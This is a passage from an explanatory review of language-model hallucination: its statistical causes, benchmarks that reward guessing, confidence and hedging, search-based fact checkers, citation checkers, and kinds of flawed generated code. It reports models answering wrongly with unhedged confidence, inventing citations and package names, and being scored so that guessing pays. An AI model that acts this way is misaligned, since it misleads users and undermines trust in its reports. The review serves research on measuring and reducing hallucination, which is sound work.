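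Kalai and colleagues then connect the error rate to facts that appear only once in the training data. They use an idea of Alan Turing's for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose a collection states 100 birthdays, counting repeats, and 20 of these belong to people whose birthdays it states only once. There is then roughly a 20% chance that the next birthday, if the collection continued, would belong to somebody new. The model has had no chance to learn that date, but it has learned that text of this kind usually gives one. So if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. (The errors need not be about the people who appeared once. Those people only indicate how many others are missing.)

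The word "about" stands for a correction that is large for small collections. The exact theorem subtracts (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, where *N* is the number of training examples. In the birthday case, the guaranteed minimum error rate is only about 8% with a million examples and about 18% with 100 million. Kalai and colleagues report that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirmed the relationship.

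The theory explains why models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, since these appear many times in the training data. It is less able to explain invented references, which are among the most familiar hallucinations. Authors publicise their work, so most publications should also appear in the data more than once. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause here is the model itself, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. If they are right, counting rare facts does not by itself explain cases like the four in the Cleveland brief.

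The theory also does not imply that hallucination is inevitable, since it applies only to calibrated models straight after pretraining. A program that looked up answers to a fixed list of questions and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it would be a very limited language model. The remaining question is why post-training does not teach models to abstain more often.

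### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore earns 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave it partial credit, though possibly less than it gave an answer containing a hallucination.

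An example comes from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, each with a single answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) used it to compare two OpenAI models from 2025 in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version of their paper for *Nature*. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and abstained on 2.6%. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on 63.2%. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, even though it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

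Kalai and colleagues propose to charge for errors and to state the charge in the question. The tester picks a confidence target, *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. For a model with probability *p* of being right, the expected score from answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*.

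With *t* = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. The 2025 version mistakenly gives 2, which the *Nature* version corrects. A model that is 80% sure should answer, since its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At 70% it should abstain, since the expected score for answering is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2. At exactly 75%, answering and abstaining have the same expected score.

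Penalizing errors reverses the SimpleQA result. If each error loses 1 point (*t* = 0.5), GPT-5-mini scores −4.8 per 100 questions and o4-mini scores −56.2. If each error loses 3 points, the scores are −46.4 and about −210. Under either penalty, both models would have scored higher by not answering at all.

Those figures apply the penalty afterwards, to models that had not been told about it. Kalai and colleagues also tested what happens when the question states the rule. When GPT-5-mini was told that errors carried no penalty and that it should always give its best guess, its abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5% and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. So it had been abstaining on some questions it could answer, and an instruction was enough to change that.

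In a further experiment, four stronger models answered each SimpleQA question twice. Each model then compared its two answers and abstained if they disagreed. This lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, but raised its score from 0.05 to 0.28 points per question when each error lost it a point. The other three models showed the same pattern. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected this change, even though it removed many false answers.

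### How much the incentives explain

The argument about incentives is convincing about the scoring itself, but the evidence that scoring causes hallucination in finished models is more indirect. Kalai and colleagues changed the instructions and the scoring. They did not train a model under the new rules to see whether it hallucinated less.

Their own results also suggest that instructions are not enough. Even when the question stated that an error would lose 3 or 9 points, all four of the stronger models answered too often and scored below zero without the comparison of two answers. Years of accuracy-based tests may have made them overconfident, as Kalai and colleagues would probably argue, but the models may also be bad at estimating their chances of being right for other reasons.

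Liu and colleagues object that better calibration does not correct a model's wrong picture of the world. For example, an agent may fail to detect the Submit button on a web page. If it is well calibrated, it may report that it is unsure how to proceed, which avoids a false statement but leaves the form unsent. This is true, but Kalai and colleagues do not claim that abstaining adds knowledge. The objection applies better to anyone who treats a low hallucination rate as proof that a model is useful.

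Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that, in practice, people rarely attach a confidence target to a question, so the model has to infer how cautious to be. A wrong guess about what an acronym stands for usually does little harm, while a wrong guess about the load limit of a lift could kill someone. Tests that state a penalty for wrong answers measure whether a model can adjust its caution when told to, but not whether it picks a sensible level by itself.

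### Accuracy, hallucination rate and net score

At least one prominent test, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), now penalizes wrong answers. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources. The model has no search engine or other tools and is told to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

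A second model marks each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8, so "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect. The test then has three main measures:

- *Accuracy* is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- *Hallucination rate* is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not answer correctly. The second number includes partly correct answers and abstentions.
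- *Net score* is the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones, per 100 questions. Jackson and colleagues called it the Omniscience Index.

The net score follows the rule of Kalai and colleagues with *t* = 0.5, since a wrong answer subtracts as much as a right answer adds.

These measures can rank models differently. Suppose two models are each asked 100 questions and give no partly correct answers. Model A gets 60 right and 24 wrong, and abstains on 16. Model B gets 30 right and 14 wrong, and abstains on 56.

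| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 30% |
| Hallucination rate | 24/40 = 60% | 14/70 = 20% |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 24/84 = 29% | 14/44 = 32% |
| Net score (an error costs 1) | 60 − 24 = 36 | 30 − 14 = 16 |
| Score if an error costs 3 | 60 − 72 = −12 | 30 − 42 = −12 |
| Score if an error costs 9 | 60 − 216 = −156 | 30 − 126 = −96 |

Model A's hallucination rate is three times Model B's, yet an answer from Model A is slightly more likely to be right. The hallucination rate measures how a model behaves when it lacks the right answer. Someone deciding whether to trust an answer they already have needs the third row, which is close to what Bang and colleagues report under a similar name. Headlines about "hallucination rates" often don't specify which of the two measures they report.

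The scores in the lower rows depend on the penalty for an error. Model A is the better choice if the penalty equals the points for a right answer, the two models tie if it is three times as large, and Model B is better beyond that. Neither model should answer unsupervised when the penalty is three or more times the points for a right answer, since not answering would score zero.

When Jackson and colleagues published the test in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, which is what a model would score by abstaining on every question. The best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

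Artificial Analysis launched the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, in October 2026 after removing questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on it than on the first version, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its maximum effort setting, has the highest net score, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79%. Models have improved greatly on this kind of question in a year.

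Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (at medium effort) and Gemini 4 Argon (at high effort) have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by a much smaller model, LFM3-1.7B, at 8%. Fable 5.2's rate can be estimated from its other two scores. If 79% of its answers are right and its net score is 67, about 12% are wrong and about 9% are partly correct or not attempted. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 12/21, or 57%, give or take a few points for rounding.

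The model with the best net score fails to give the right answer less often, but when it does fail, it still gives a wrong answer more than half the time. With a rate of 4%, the two Gemini models can be wrong on at most four questions in 100, compared with about 12 for Fable 5.2, but they must also answer fewer questions correctly. Someone who can look up whatever the model declines to answer may reasonably prefer one of the Gemini models.

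Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists AA-Omniscience among the nine tests in the company's general ranking of models. This is close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for, who thought separate hallucination tests would have little influence while the main rankings rewarded guessing. AA-Omniscience does not show how models behave with a search engine, or in long answers such as those in HalluHard, where a single response can mix true and false claims.

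### Wrong answers rarely sound unsure

Marking an answer as right, wrong or missing ignores how confidently it is worded. Readers have more reason to check "I think it was 1951, but I'm not certain" than "It was 1951", yet both get the same mark. If models reliably hedged their wrong answers, a high hallucination rate would matter less.

*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with downloadable weights, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, on 142 factual questions and found that they mostly didn't hedge. Each question came in a clear version and a version with a key detail missing. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Nobody asked the models to state their confidence, so any hedging in their wording was unprompted.

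Models gave 75.3% of their wrong answers without a hedge, ranging from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. They hedged more often when they were wrong (24.7% of answers) than when they were right (11.1%). A hedged answer was wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for an unhedged one. But if a reader took one right and one wrong answer at random and used the wording to pick out the wrong one, guessing when they sounded equally sure, the reader would succeed only 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

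The incomplete questions are more worrying because a model has to guess what they are about in order to answer them. The models asked for clarification or declined on 33.7% of them. When they answered, 52.0% of the answers were wrong, compared with 39.1% for the clear versions. They hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to clear ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The models mentioned that something was missing or stated what they had assumed in only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions.

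These percentages depend on what counts as a hedge. Sadi and colleagues counted phrases such as "I think" and "might", but grouped "likely" and "generally" with plain statements in a middle category, so some of the 75.3% contained a mild qualification. The grouping seems fair, because mild qualifications can be uninformative. When Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT what "PGGB" stands for, it said the meaning depends on context, then offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. The answer was wrong, and the opening qualification did not indicate that the model had made it up.

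The study has other limits. It tested no commercial models, told the models to answer concisely (which may discourage hedging), and ran the reasoning models at their lowest effort. Fourteen questions referred to answer options the models could not see. The results are good evidence about these five models in this setting, but weaker evidence about Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

A model's confidence is easier to check when the model states it as a number, such as "70% sure", but a model whose stated confidence matches its accuracy can still hallucinate often. A model that answered every question wrongly with 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated, as Kalai and colleagues point out, but most people would prefer that it not answer.

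Even deciding which answers are wrong can be hard. Two of the researchers on *Wrong with Confidence* marked the responses and agreed about correctness on 92.5% of a shared sample. A later check found that both had marked most requests for clarification, such as "I'm not sure which team you're referring to", as wrong answers. Sadi and colleagues had to reclassify 247 replies as abstentions. The problem had not shown up in the high agreement rate because both raters were making the same mistake.

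## Checking facts with search

A short factual answer is usually right, wrong or missing, but a paragraph can mix true statements with false ones and some that nobody can check. Checking tools therefore usually split the text into *atomic claims*, single statements that they can look up separately, and search for evidence on each. A model then revises the claims that fail.

### One paragraph, step by step

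Suppose a model writes this about a famous American general:

> Douglas MacArthur commanded United Nations forces in the Korean War until President Truman relieved him in April 1951. Mark Clark replaced him, and was still in command when the two sides signed an armistice in July 1953. The dismissal shocked Washington and deterred later generals from criticising presidents in public.

A typical checker would process it as follows:

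1. **Split.** A language model rewrites the paragraph as separate claims, puts names in place of pronouns, and leaves out the earthquake, which is a figure of speech.
2. **Write queries.** For the claim about Clark, the model might search for "who replaced MacArthur as UN commander".
3. **Retrieve evidence.** The software collects search results or whole pages.
4. **Judge.** A model compares each claim with its evidence.
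5. **Score.** The software computes the share of claims that the evidence does not support.
6. **Revise.** A model rewrites the paragraph using the verdicts and the evidence.

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| MacArthur commanded UN forces in the Korean War | Standard histories agree | Supported |
| Truman relieved MacArthur in April 1951 | Standard histories agree | Supported |
| Clark replaced MacArthur | Matthew Ridgway did, and Clark replaced Ridgway in 1952 | Contradicted |
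| Clark was in command at the armistice of July 1953 | Standard histories agree | Supported |
| The dismissal deterred later generals from criticising presidents in public | No direct record either way | Inconclusive |

Two of the five claims are unsupported, or 40%.

Each step can go wrong. If the splitter leaves "He was still in command" unchanged, nobody can tell who "he" is. If it adds trivial claims such as "Truman was a president", the unsupported share falls although the paragraph is no better, and three such additions would bring it down to 25%. A query that repeats the error, such as "Mark Clark replaced MacArthur", may find pages about Clark's time in Korea that don't mention when it began, and the judge could wrongly accept those as support. A wrong name and an open historical question count equally in the score.

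Correcting one claim can make another false. The natural correction here is to replace "Mark Clark" with "Matthew Ridgway", but the sentence would then wrongly put Ridgway in command in July 1953. The checker therefore has to run again on the new text.

### From FActScore to VeriScore

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) set out the basic method, which scores a response by the fraction of its claims that a chosen source supports. It grades claims rather than whole sentences because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 claims on average, and about 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims. A model's FActScore is its average score over the prompts it answers. The score measures agreement with the chosen source, such as Wikipedia, rather than truth.

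Min and colleagues had three systems write biographies of 183 people and paid freelancers to check the claims against Wikipedia. Each system's score was the share of its claims that Wikipedia supported. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and Perplexity, which had a search engine, 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. Checking by hand cost $4 per biography, so they also built an automatic checker, which estimated a model's overall score with an error below 2%.

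An overall score can be accurate even if many individual verdicts are wrong, since false acceptances and false rejections partly cancel out. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had three people with full internet access check 786 claims from biographies. The automatic FActScore agreed with the majority on only 70%, mainly because it looked at a single Wikipedia page. For example, one biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty included the claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. The film's page confirms this, but FActScore rejected the claim because Flaherty's page doesn't mention it.

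SAFE, a method from 2024, searches Google instead. A model rewrites each claim to make sense alone, discards claims it considers irrelevant, and then searches five times, using the earlier results to write each new query. SAFE's verdicts matched the human majority's on 84% of the claims, but it took about 28 minutes and cost 49 cents per response. Zhao and colleagues' own method, BAFE, checks Wikipedia first and runs a single Google search for whatever remains unsupported. Its verdicts matched on 89% of the claims, and it took 7 minutes and cost 7 cents per response. SAFE's extra searches often returned duplicates or irrelevant text that distracted the judge. BAFE's advantage might be smaller on other subjects, since Wikipedia is unusually well suited to checking biographies.

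*VeriScore* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) changes how a text is split into claims. FActScore and SAFE try to turn everything in a text into claims, which can produce items like "3.2 is a number". SAFE extracted four overlapping claims from a passage about Longwood House, starting with "Longwood House is a place", so one fact could count several times. VeriScore extracts only claims about particular events or states that evidence could in principle confirm or refute. Its model also receives the neighbouring sentences so that it can replace pronouns correctly. Three raters compared the two sets of claims and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements.

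However, some claims lose part of their meaning when split into separate facts. One example is the claim that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. A checker could confirm both the victory and the reputation without learning whether the victory strengthened the reputation. The claim about later generals has the same problem.

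Another problem is that a model can score well on *s*/*n* by writing very little. VeriScore therefore uses a measure from SAFE that also rewards completeness. Precision *P* is *s*/*n*, and recall *R* is *s*/*K*, capped at 1, where *K* is the number of supported claims a full answer should contain. The F1 formula combines the two into one score. With *K* set at 6, the MacArthur paragraph has a precision of 0.6, a recall of 0.5 and a score of about 0.55. Song and colleagues set *K* at the median number of claims models produced for each type of task, so a short, correct answer loses points if other models were wordy, which they acknowledge is debatable.

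### Why search snippets mislead

SAFE and VeriScore both get their evidence from Serper, a service that returns Google results as titles, links and short extracts (*snippets*), and neither opens the linked pages.

Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims using only these search snippets. They marked 176 claims (55%) as supported and 9 (2.8%) as contradicted. For another 128 (40%), the snippets neither supported nor contradicted some part of the claim, and for the remaining 7 they conflicted. VeriScore classes all but the supported claims as "unsupported", but only 9 of the 144 unsupported claims in this sample had clear evidence against them. An unsupported rate based on snippets can therefore be far higher than the rate of false statements.

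One failed claim was that Japanese people encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. No search snippet mentioned both the stuffed tigers and the era. A specialist might find the answer in a museum catalogue or a trade history, but would have to read more than a few lines.

Snippets can also make a false claim look well supported. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that described SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions, as covering "time-sensitive knowledge". The cited paper exists and does present challenging questions on diverse topics, but its designers required answers that would not change over time. A checker that saw only the title and a sentence about hard questions would probably accept this false description.

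### HalluHard's design

Fan and colleagues published HalluHard in February 2026 to test longer conversations with a judge that reads the cited sources. It has 950 opening questions in four domains:

- 250 legal questions, mostly from an earlier study of legal research tools, with 50 more based on California bar exams;
- 250 research questions based on the abstracts of scientific papers, half of them with 5 to 30 citations and half with more than 1,000;
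- 250 medical questions based on published guidelines;
- 200 programming questions in Python, R, Scala and Elixir.

The model answers the opening question and two follow-ups from a second model playing the user, for three turns in total. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims. To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the opening questions in each of the first three domains and checked up to five claims per response, or at most 1,500 claims per domain. They used all 200 programming questions.

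In the legal, research and medical domains, the judge first extracts claims that come with a citation. It then searches up to five times, stopping early if it has enough evidence, and can open web pages and PDFs. It selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words, and uses them to decide whether the cited source exists and matches the citation (*reference grounding*) and whether the source supports what the model attributes to it (*content grounding*). A claim that fails either test counts as a hallucination. In programming, where citations are rare, the judge instead looks for packages and functions that do not exist and fails the whole response if it finds any.

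These rules are strict. Under the legal instructions, a citation with the wrong year fails even if the case is easy to identify, and partial support counts as no support. A true statement with an invented reference also fails. HalluHard's rates therefore include true claims with inadequate citations, so they are higher than the rate of false claims alone.

Two postgraduate students took about ten hours to label the claims in ten responses to research questions, a little over 120 claims in total. The table shows how often they agreed with each other, and how often three automatic judges agreed with their consensus.

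| Comparison | Agreement on references | Agreement on content |
|---|---|---|
| The two students | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge and the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| An OpenAI model with web search and the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE and the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |

All three judges did well at checking whether a source exists, which a title in the search results can often settle. They did worse on content. HalluHard's judge agreed with the students most often there, but still disagreed with them on about one content decision in eight. Its advantage over SAFE was only about seven claims in this sample, all from one domain, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

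### What web search changed

Fan and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and GPT-5.2 with thinking (December 2025), both with and without web search. The table gives the models' hallucination rates.

| Model | Mean | Research | Medical | Legal | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 44.8% | 25.7% |
| Opus 4.5 with search | 30.2% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 33.0% | 29.0% |
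| GPT-5.2 thinking | 53.8% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking with search | 38.2% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 35.6% | 15.8% |

Search halved Opus's mean rate and reduced GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter. But with search, Opus did slightly worse on programming, with about 20 more bad responses out of 600, and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on legal questions. Both increases are small enough to be due to chance. GPT-5.2's legal rate also ranged from 25.7% to 33.5% when Fan and colleagues varied how long it reasoned, and it did not fall steadily with more reasoning. Still, there is no sign that search helped in either domain, which is surprising for legal questions, where finding and reading the right case should help.

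On research questions, search greatly reduced invented or mismatched references, but left more trouble with what the models said about their sources.

| Model | Reference failures | Content failures |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |

Even with search, about 30% of Opus's claims and half of GPT-5.2's cited a source for something the judge could not find in it. Fan and colleagues suggest this is partly because many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open directly from the search results. A model might therefore find the right paper but describe its contents from memory or from a summary. Opus also cited encyclopedias more often, while GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often. This probably explains some of Opus's lower rate of unsupported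 claims, since its sources were easier to read and check. Someone who needs the original research might still find GPT-5.2's sources more useful.

The rates rose over the three turns in every domain except programming. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own earlier mistakes, and found that 4% to 20% of the wrong references in the first turn reappeared in later turns. That probably explains only part of the rise. Zhao and colleagues changed a correct date in the first sentence of a biography to a wrong one and had GPT-4o continue. The rest of the text was no less accurate, at 91.2% compared with 90.8% for the original. They found that accuracy fell as the text went on mainly because the model ran out of facts it could recall reliably and moved on to ones it recalled less reliably. Follow-up questions could have the same effect, since they usually call for more detail.

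These models are about a year old, and newer ones have improved on other tests. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on AA-Omniscience, compared with 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune (2026) found from archived copies that OpenAI's launch post for Astra first gave a rate of 4.2% and then, a few hours later, 2%. None of these figures can be converted into a HalluHard rate, which covers claims together with their citations.

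Google's FACTS tests also suggest that search helps some models much more than others. According to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, Opus 4.5 scored 30.6% on questions it had to answer from memory and 73.2% on questions where it could search. Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% and 83.8%. The two tests use different questions, so the differences in score do not directly measure the effect of search.

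### Checking citations

Checking whether a reference exists seems to be the easiest part of checking facts with search, because databases list most published papers. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) cites an audit that found invented references in 53 of the 4,841 papers that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepted in 2025. Another conference, ICLR, ran an automatic checker in 2026 and rejected papers that were confirmed to contain invented references, but it reported many false alarms.

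HALLMARK tests such checkers on 2,526 references, of which 1,036 are genuine and correct. The rest contain 14 types of error. Some are easy to find, such as a publication date in the future, but others are subtle, such as a real title with one word changed or a real paper credited to another paper's authors. The checkers are given only the bibliographic details, so the test does not cover whether a paper supports the sentence that cites it.

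Kim and colleagues argue that the rate at which a checker flags genuine references matters most in practice, because most references are genuine. They use 2% as a realistic share of bad references. The table applies their error rates to 1,000 references, of which 20 are bad and 980 are genuine.

| Checker | Bad references flagged | Good references flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
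| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory | 10 | 49 | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, from memory | 18 | 158 | 10% |
| GPT-5.1, from memory | 17 | 403 | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | 19 | 468 | 4% |
| bibtex-updater, then Sonnet 4.6 | 20 | 36 | 35% |

With access to the CrossRef, OpenAlex and arXiv databases, GPT-5.1 found two or three more bad references but also flagged about 65 more good ones. Each database covers only part of the literature, and the model tended to flag a reference as soon as one of them had no match. A better rule is to flag a reference only if all the databases lack it or a record contradicts it, and to send the remaining doubtful cases to a person.

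The last row comes close to this. A program called bibtex-updater uses fixed rules to compare each reference with database records, and passes only the uncertain ones to Sonnet 4.6, which can also look things up. Kim and colleagues developed this program alongside the benchmark's list of errors, so they treat the result as an upper limit. Even so, almost two thirds of its flags would be false alarms at a 2% base rate.

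Recent papers are a further problem for models working from memory. On a separate set of references to papers from 2024 and 2025, GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 76% of the genuine ones, compared with 41% on the main test. A paper published after a model's training cutoff looks much like an invented one, unless the model allows for the paper being too new.

The ranking also depends on what counts as a hallucinated citation. If a reference names a real paper but the wrong conference, some people would call it a hallucination and others a typing error. When Kim and colleagues counted flags on real but badly cited papers as false positives, bibtex-updater did better alone than combined with Sonnet. Conferences have not agreed on a definition, even though a flag can have serious consequences for an author.

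### Comparing quantities

Once a checker has the right source, it still has to determine whether two wordings mean the same thing. Numbers with units are a common difficulty. If a paper gives a temperature of 95 °C and a summary gives 368.15 K, the summary is correct, because a temperature in kelvin is the Celsius figure plus 273.15. But if the paper gives a drug concentration as 12 nM and the summary gives it as 12 mg/mL, the summary is badly wrong, even though the number is the same.

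Zhang (2026), in *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers*, trained a small language model to compare sentences from scientific papers with summaries of them. The model recognised 96.7% of the correct summaries, but only 36.5% after Zhang converted quantities in them to equivalent units. It had apparently learned to match the way the numbers were written.

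A program with a table of units can do these conversions exactly. Zhang used its rules to generate extra training examples, each pairing a quantity with an equivalent one. After this training, the model recognised 98.2% of the converted summaries without running any rules during checking. Zhang's rule-based checker did much worse on the whole task, which also includes errors such as "higher" for "lower" and unsupported claims of cause. Combining its results with the trained model's did not help.

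The same code produced the training examples and the test, so the 98.2% result shows that the model learned the kinds of conversion in the table. That result may not extend to units outside the table. The problem mainly affects small, cheap checkers. On the full set of 1,500 examples, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did better than Zhang's trained model without special training.

### Revising the text

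*FactCorrector* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) focuses on correcting responses whose claims fail the check. Its method splits a response into claims and retrieves passages for each. A model estimates how strongly each passage supports or contradicts the claims and the other passages, and the software combines these estimates into a probability that each claim is true. Claims below 0.5 count as false, and claims at exactly 0.5 count as unverified. A model then rewrites the response, with instructions to correct the false claims using the retrieved passages and to remove the unverified ones. The software keeps the new version only if a larger share of its claims has support, and repeats the process until that share reaches a target or stops rising.

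They tested it on 200 answers to questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The answers came from a collection in which people wrote half of the answers and a model wrote the other half with deliberate errors. The table gives the share of supported claims before and after correction. "From memory" means the model rewrote the answer without search results.

| Model | Before | FactCorrector | CRITIC | From memory |
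|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 97% | 90% | 95% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 70% | 93% | 88% | 91% |
| Granite 4.0 Small | 74% | 93% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 62% | 84% | 58% | 72% |

FactCorrector's gains are large, but three of the four models did almost as well from memory. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues suggest that their training data probably included similar Reddit discussions. The scores come from the same assessment method that guided the revisions, which was also a problem in CRITIC's toxicity experiment. The results also vary with the model doing the assessment. The original answers are the same in every row of the "before" column, but the share of claims rated as supported ranges from 62% to 78%.

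In a small but more informative human study, reviewers looked at 30 corrected answers, which originally had an average of 2.3 wrong claims and 4.4 right ones. FactCorrector fixed 67.4% of the wrong claims, but it fully preserved only 60.9% of the right ones and failed to preserve 27.7%. On average, it corrected about 1.6 errors per answer and lost or spoiled about 1.2 true statements. Some of these losses may not matter to the reader, because the corrected answers were still relevant to the question. But a score based only on the share of supported claims cannot reveal the losses, since deleting a true claim hardly lowers the score and deleting a doubtful one raises it.

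Revision helps little when the original text is already accurate. FactCorrector made almost no difference to answers to history questions, where typically over 89% of the claims already had support. CRITIC lowered the share of supported claims in these answers for all four models.

### Claims that search cannot settle

Some claims remain unresolved because no available source covers them. How much a missing record proves depends on whether one ought to exist. A published court decision should be in a legal database, so its absence is good evidence that somebody invented it. But there is no list of everything that Japanese people had seen by 1868, so the lack of a record of the stuffed tigers proves little. The claim that the actress Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra* falls between these cases. Min and colleagues counted it as an error because neither Faye's Wikipedia page nor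 the film's mentioned the other. Those omissions are reasonable evidence against a leading role but weak evidence against a small one.

Some evidence is not public. *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that models asked to write misinformation could credit real institutions with claims that a fact-checking agent with web search could not verify without experts or private data.

A source can also be wrong. Min and colleagues examined 30 of Perplexity's unsupported claims and traced one to Wikipedia. Perplexity had written that the 2014 film *Kick* brought the producer Sajid Nadiadwala "various" awards for a first-time director. The Wikipedia article contained this sentence, but its table of awards listed only one, and the news story it cited did not support "various". A checker that retrieved only that sentence would have accepted the claim. Finding more pages helps only if they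 are independent, and many web pages copy from Wikipedia.

When sources conflict, someone has to decide which to trust. FActScore assumes that its source contains no conflicts. FactCorrector can give each passage a starting probability of being right, such as 0.99 for a reliable source and less for others, but a person has to choose those numbers. To test how correctors handle conflict, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues gave them 100 true claims, which they should have left alone, along with passages for and against each one. According to a model that compared the claims before and after correction, FactCorrector kept the meaning of 60 to 87 of them, depending on which model it used, and CRITIC kept 20 to 41.

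Some conflicts between pages disappear once the checker looks at dates, as when pages name different chief fire officers of Hertfordshire. The claim that MacArthur's dismissal deterred later generals is harder to check, because it depends on what they would have said if Truman had kept MacArthur. A search can find historians who argue for or against the claim, and a careful revision would name them instead of stating the claim as fact.

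## What counts as flawed code and how it is measured

Code is easier to check than many factual claims because anyone can run it, provided people agree on what it should do. Researchers usually define this with a set of tests and count how often a model's code passes them. These counts are only as reliable as the tests, and in 2026 OpenAI found serious faults in two of the most widely used test sets.

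### Four kinds of flaw

The most obvious flaw is code that does not run. This attempt to add up the odd elements in even positions lacks a closing bracket:

```python
def odd_sum(numbers):
    return sum(n for n in numbers[::2] if n % 2 == 1
```

Python reports a syntax error and stops before computing anything. With the bracket in place, the function would be correct, since `numbers[::2]` selects the elements in even positions and `n % 2 == 1` keeps those with odd values.

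Other code runs but gives wrong results:

```python
def odd_sum(numbers):
    return sum(numbers[::2])
```

This is the familiar function that ignores the word "odd", and it produces no error message.

Code can also do what the user asked and still be insecure:

```python
def record(log, time, message):
    log.write(f"[{time}] Received: {message}\n")
```

The function writes each message on its own line of a log file, but a message can contain a line break. Someone who sends "hello", a line break and "[09:31] Received: payment approved" adds a second entry that looks genuine. This is log injection, and removing line breaks from the message prevents it.

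Finally, code can name a package or function that does not exist:

```
npm install @ember/service
```

This command requests a package that does not exist on npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages. `@ember/service` is a real part of Ember, a toolkit for building websites, but it ships only inside Ember's main package. Models make similar mistakes with functions, such as calling `sort()` on a Python tuple, a kind of fixed list that has no such function.

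These kinds of flaw overlap, because a program that calls a missing function also crashes when it reaches that line. Invented names are still worth counting separately, since a stranger can later create a package under the invented name. HalluHard checks only for invented names in its programming questions.

### Which flaws are most common

Dou, Jia and colleagues (2024) classified 5,072 bugs in Python programs written by seven models in *What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?* A script first sorted the bugs into three types by what the Python interpreter reported. A *syntax bug* means Python could not read the program, a *runtime bug* means the program crashed, and a *functional bug* means it ran but failed a test. Then 22 people with software engineering backgrounds examined the programs and divided the bugs into 12 narrower types.

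The table shows the results for GPT-4, the strongest of the seven, as a share of all the programs it wrote.

| Problem set | Syntax bug | Runtime bug | Functional bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (short exercises) | 0.6% | 0.6% | 13.4% |
| MBPP+ (introductory exercises) | 0.3% | 4.0% | 16.5% |
| APPS+ (up to competition level) | 1.2% | 7.2% | 39.3% |
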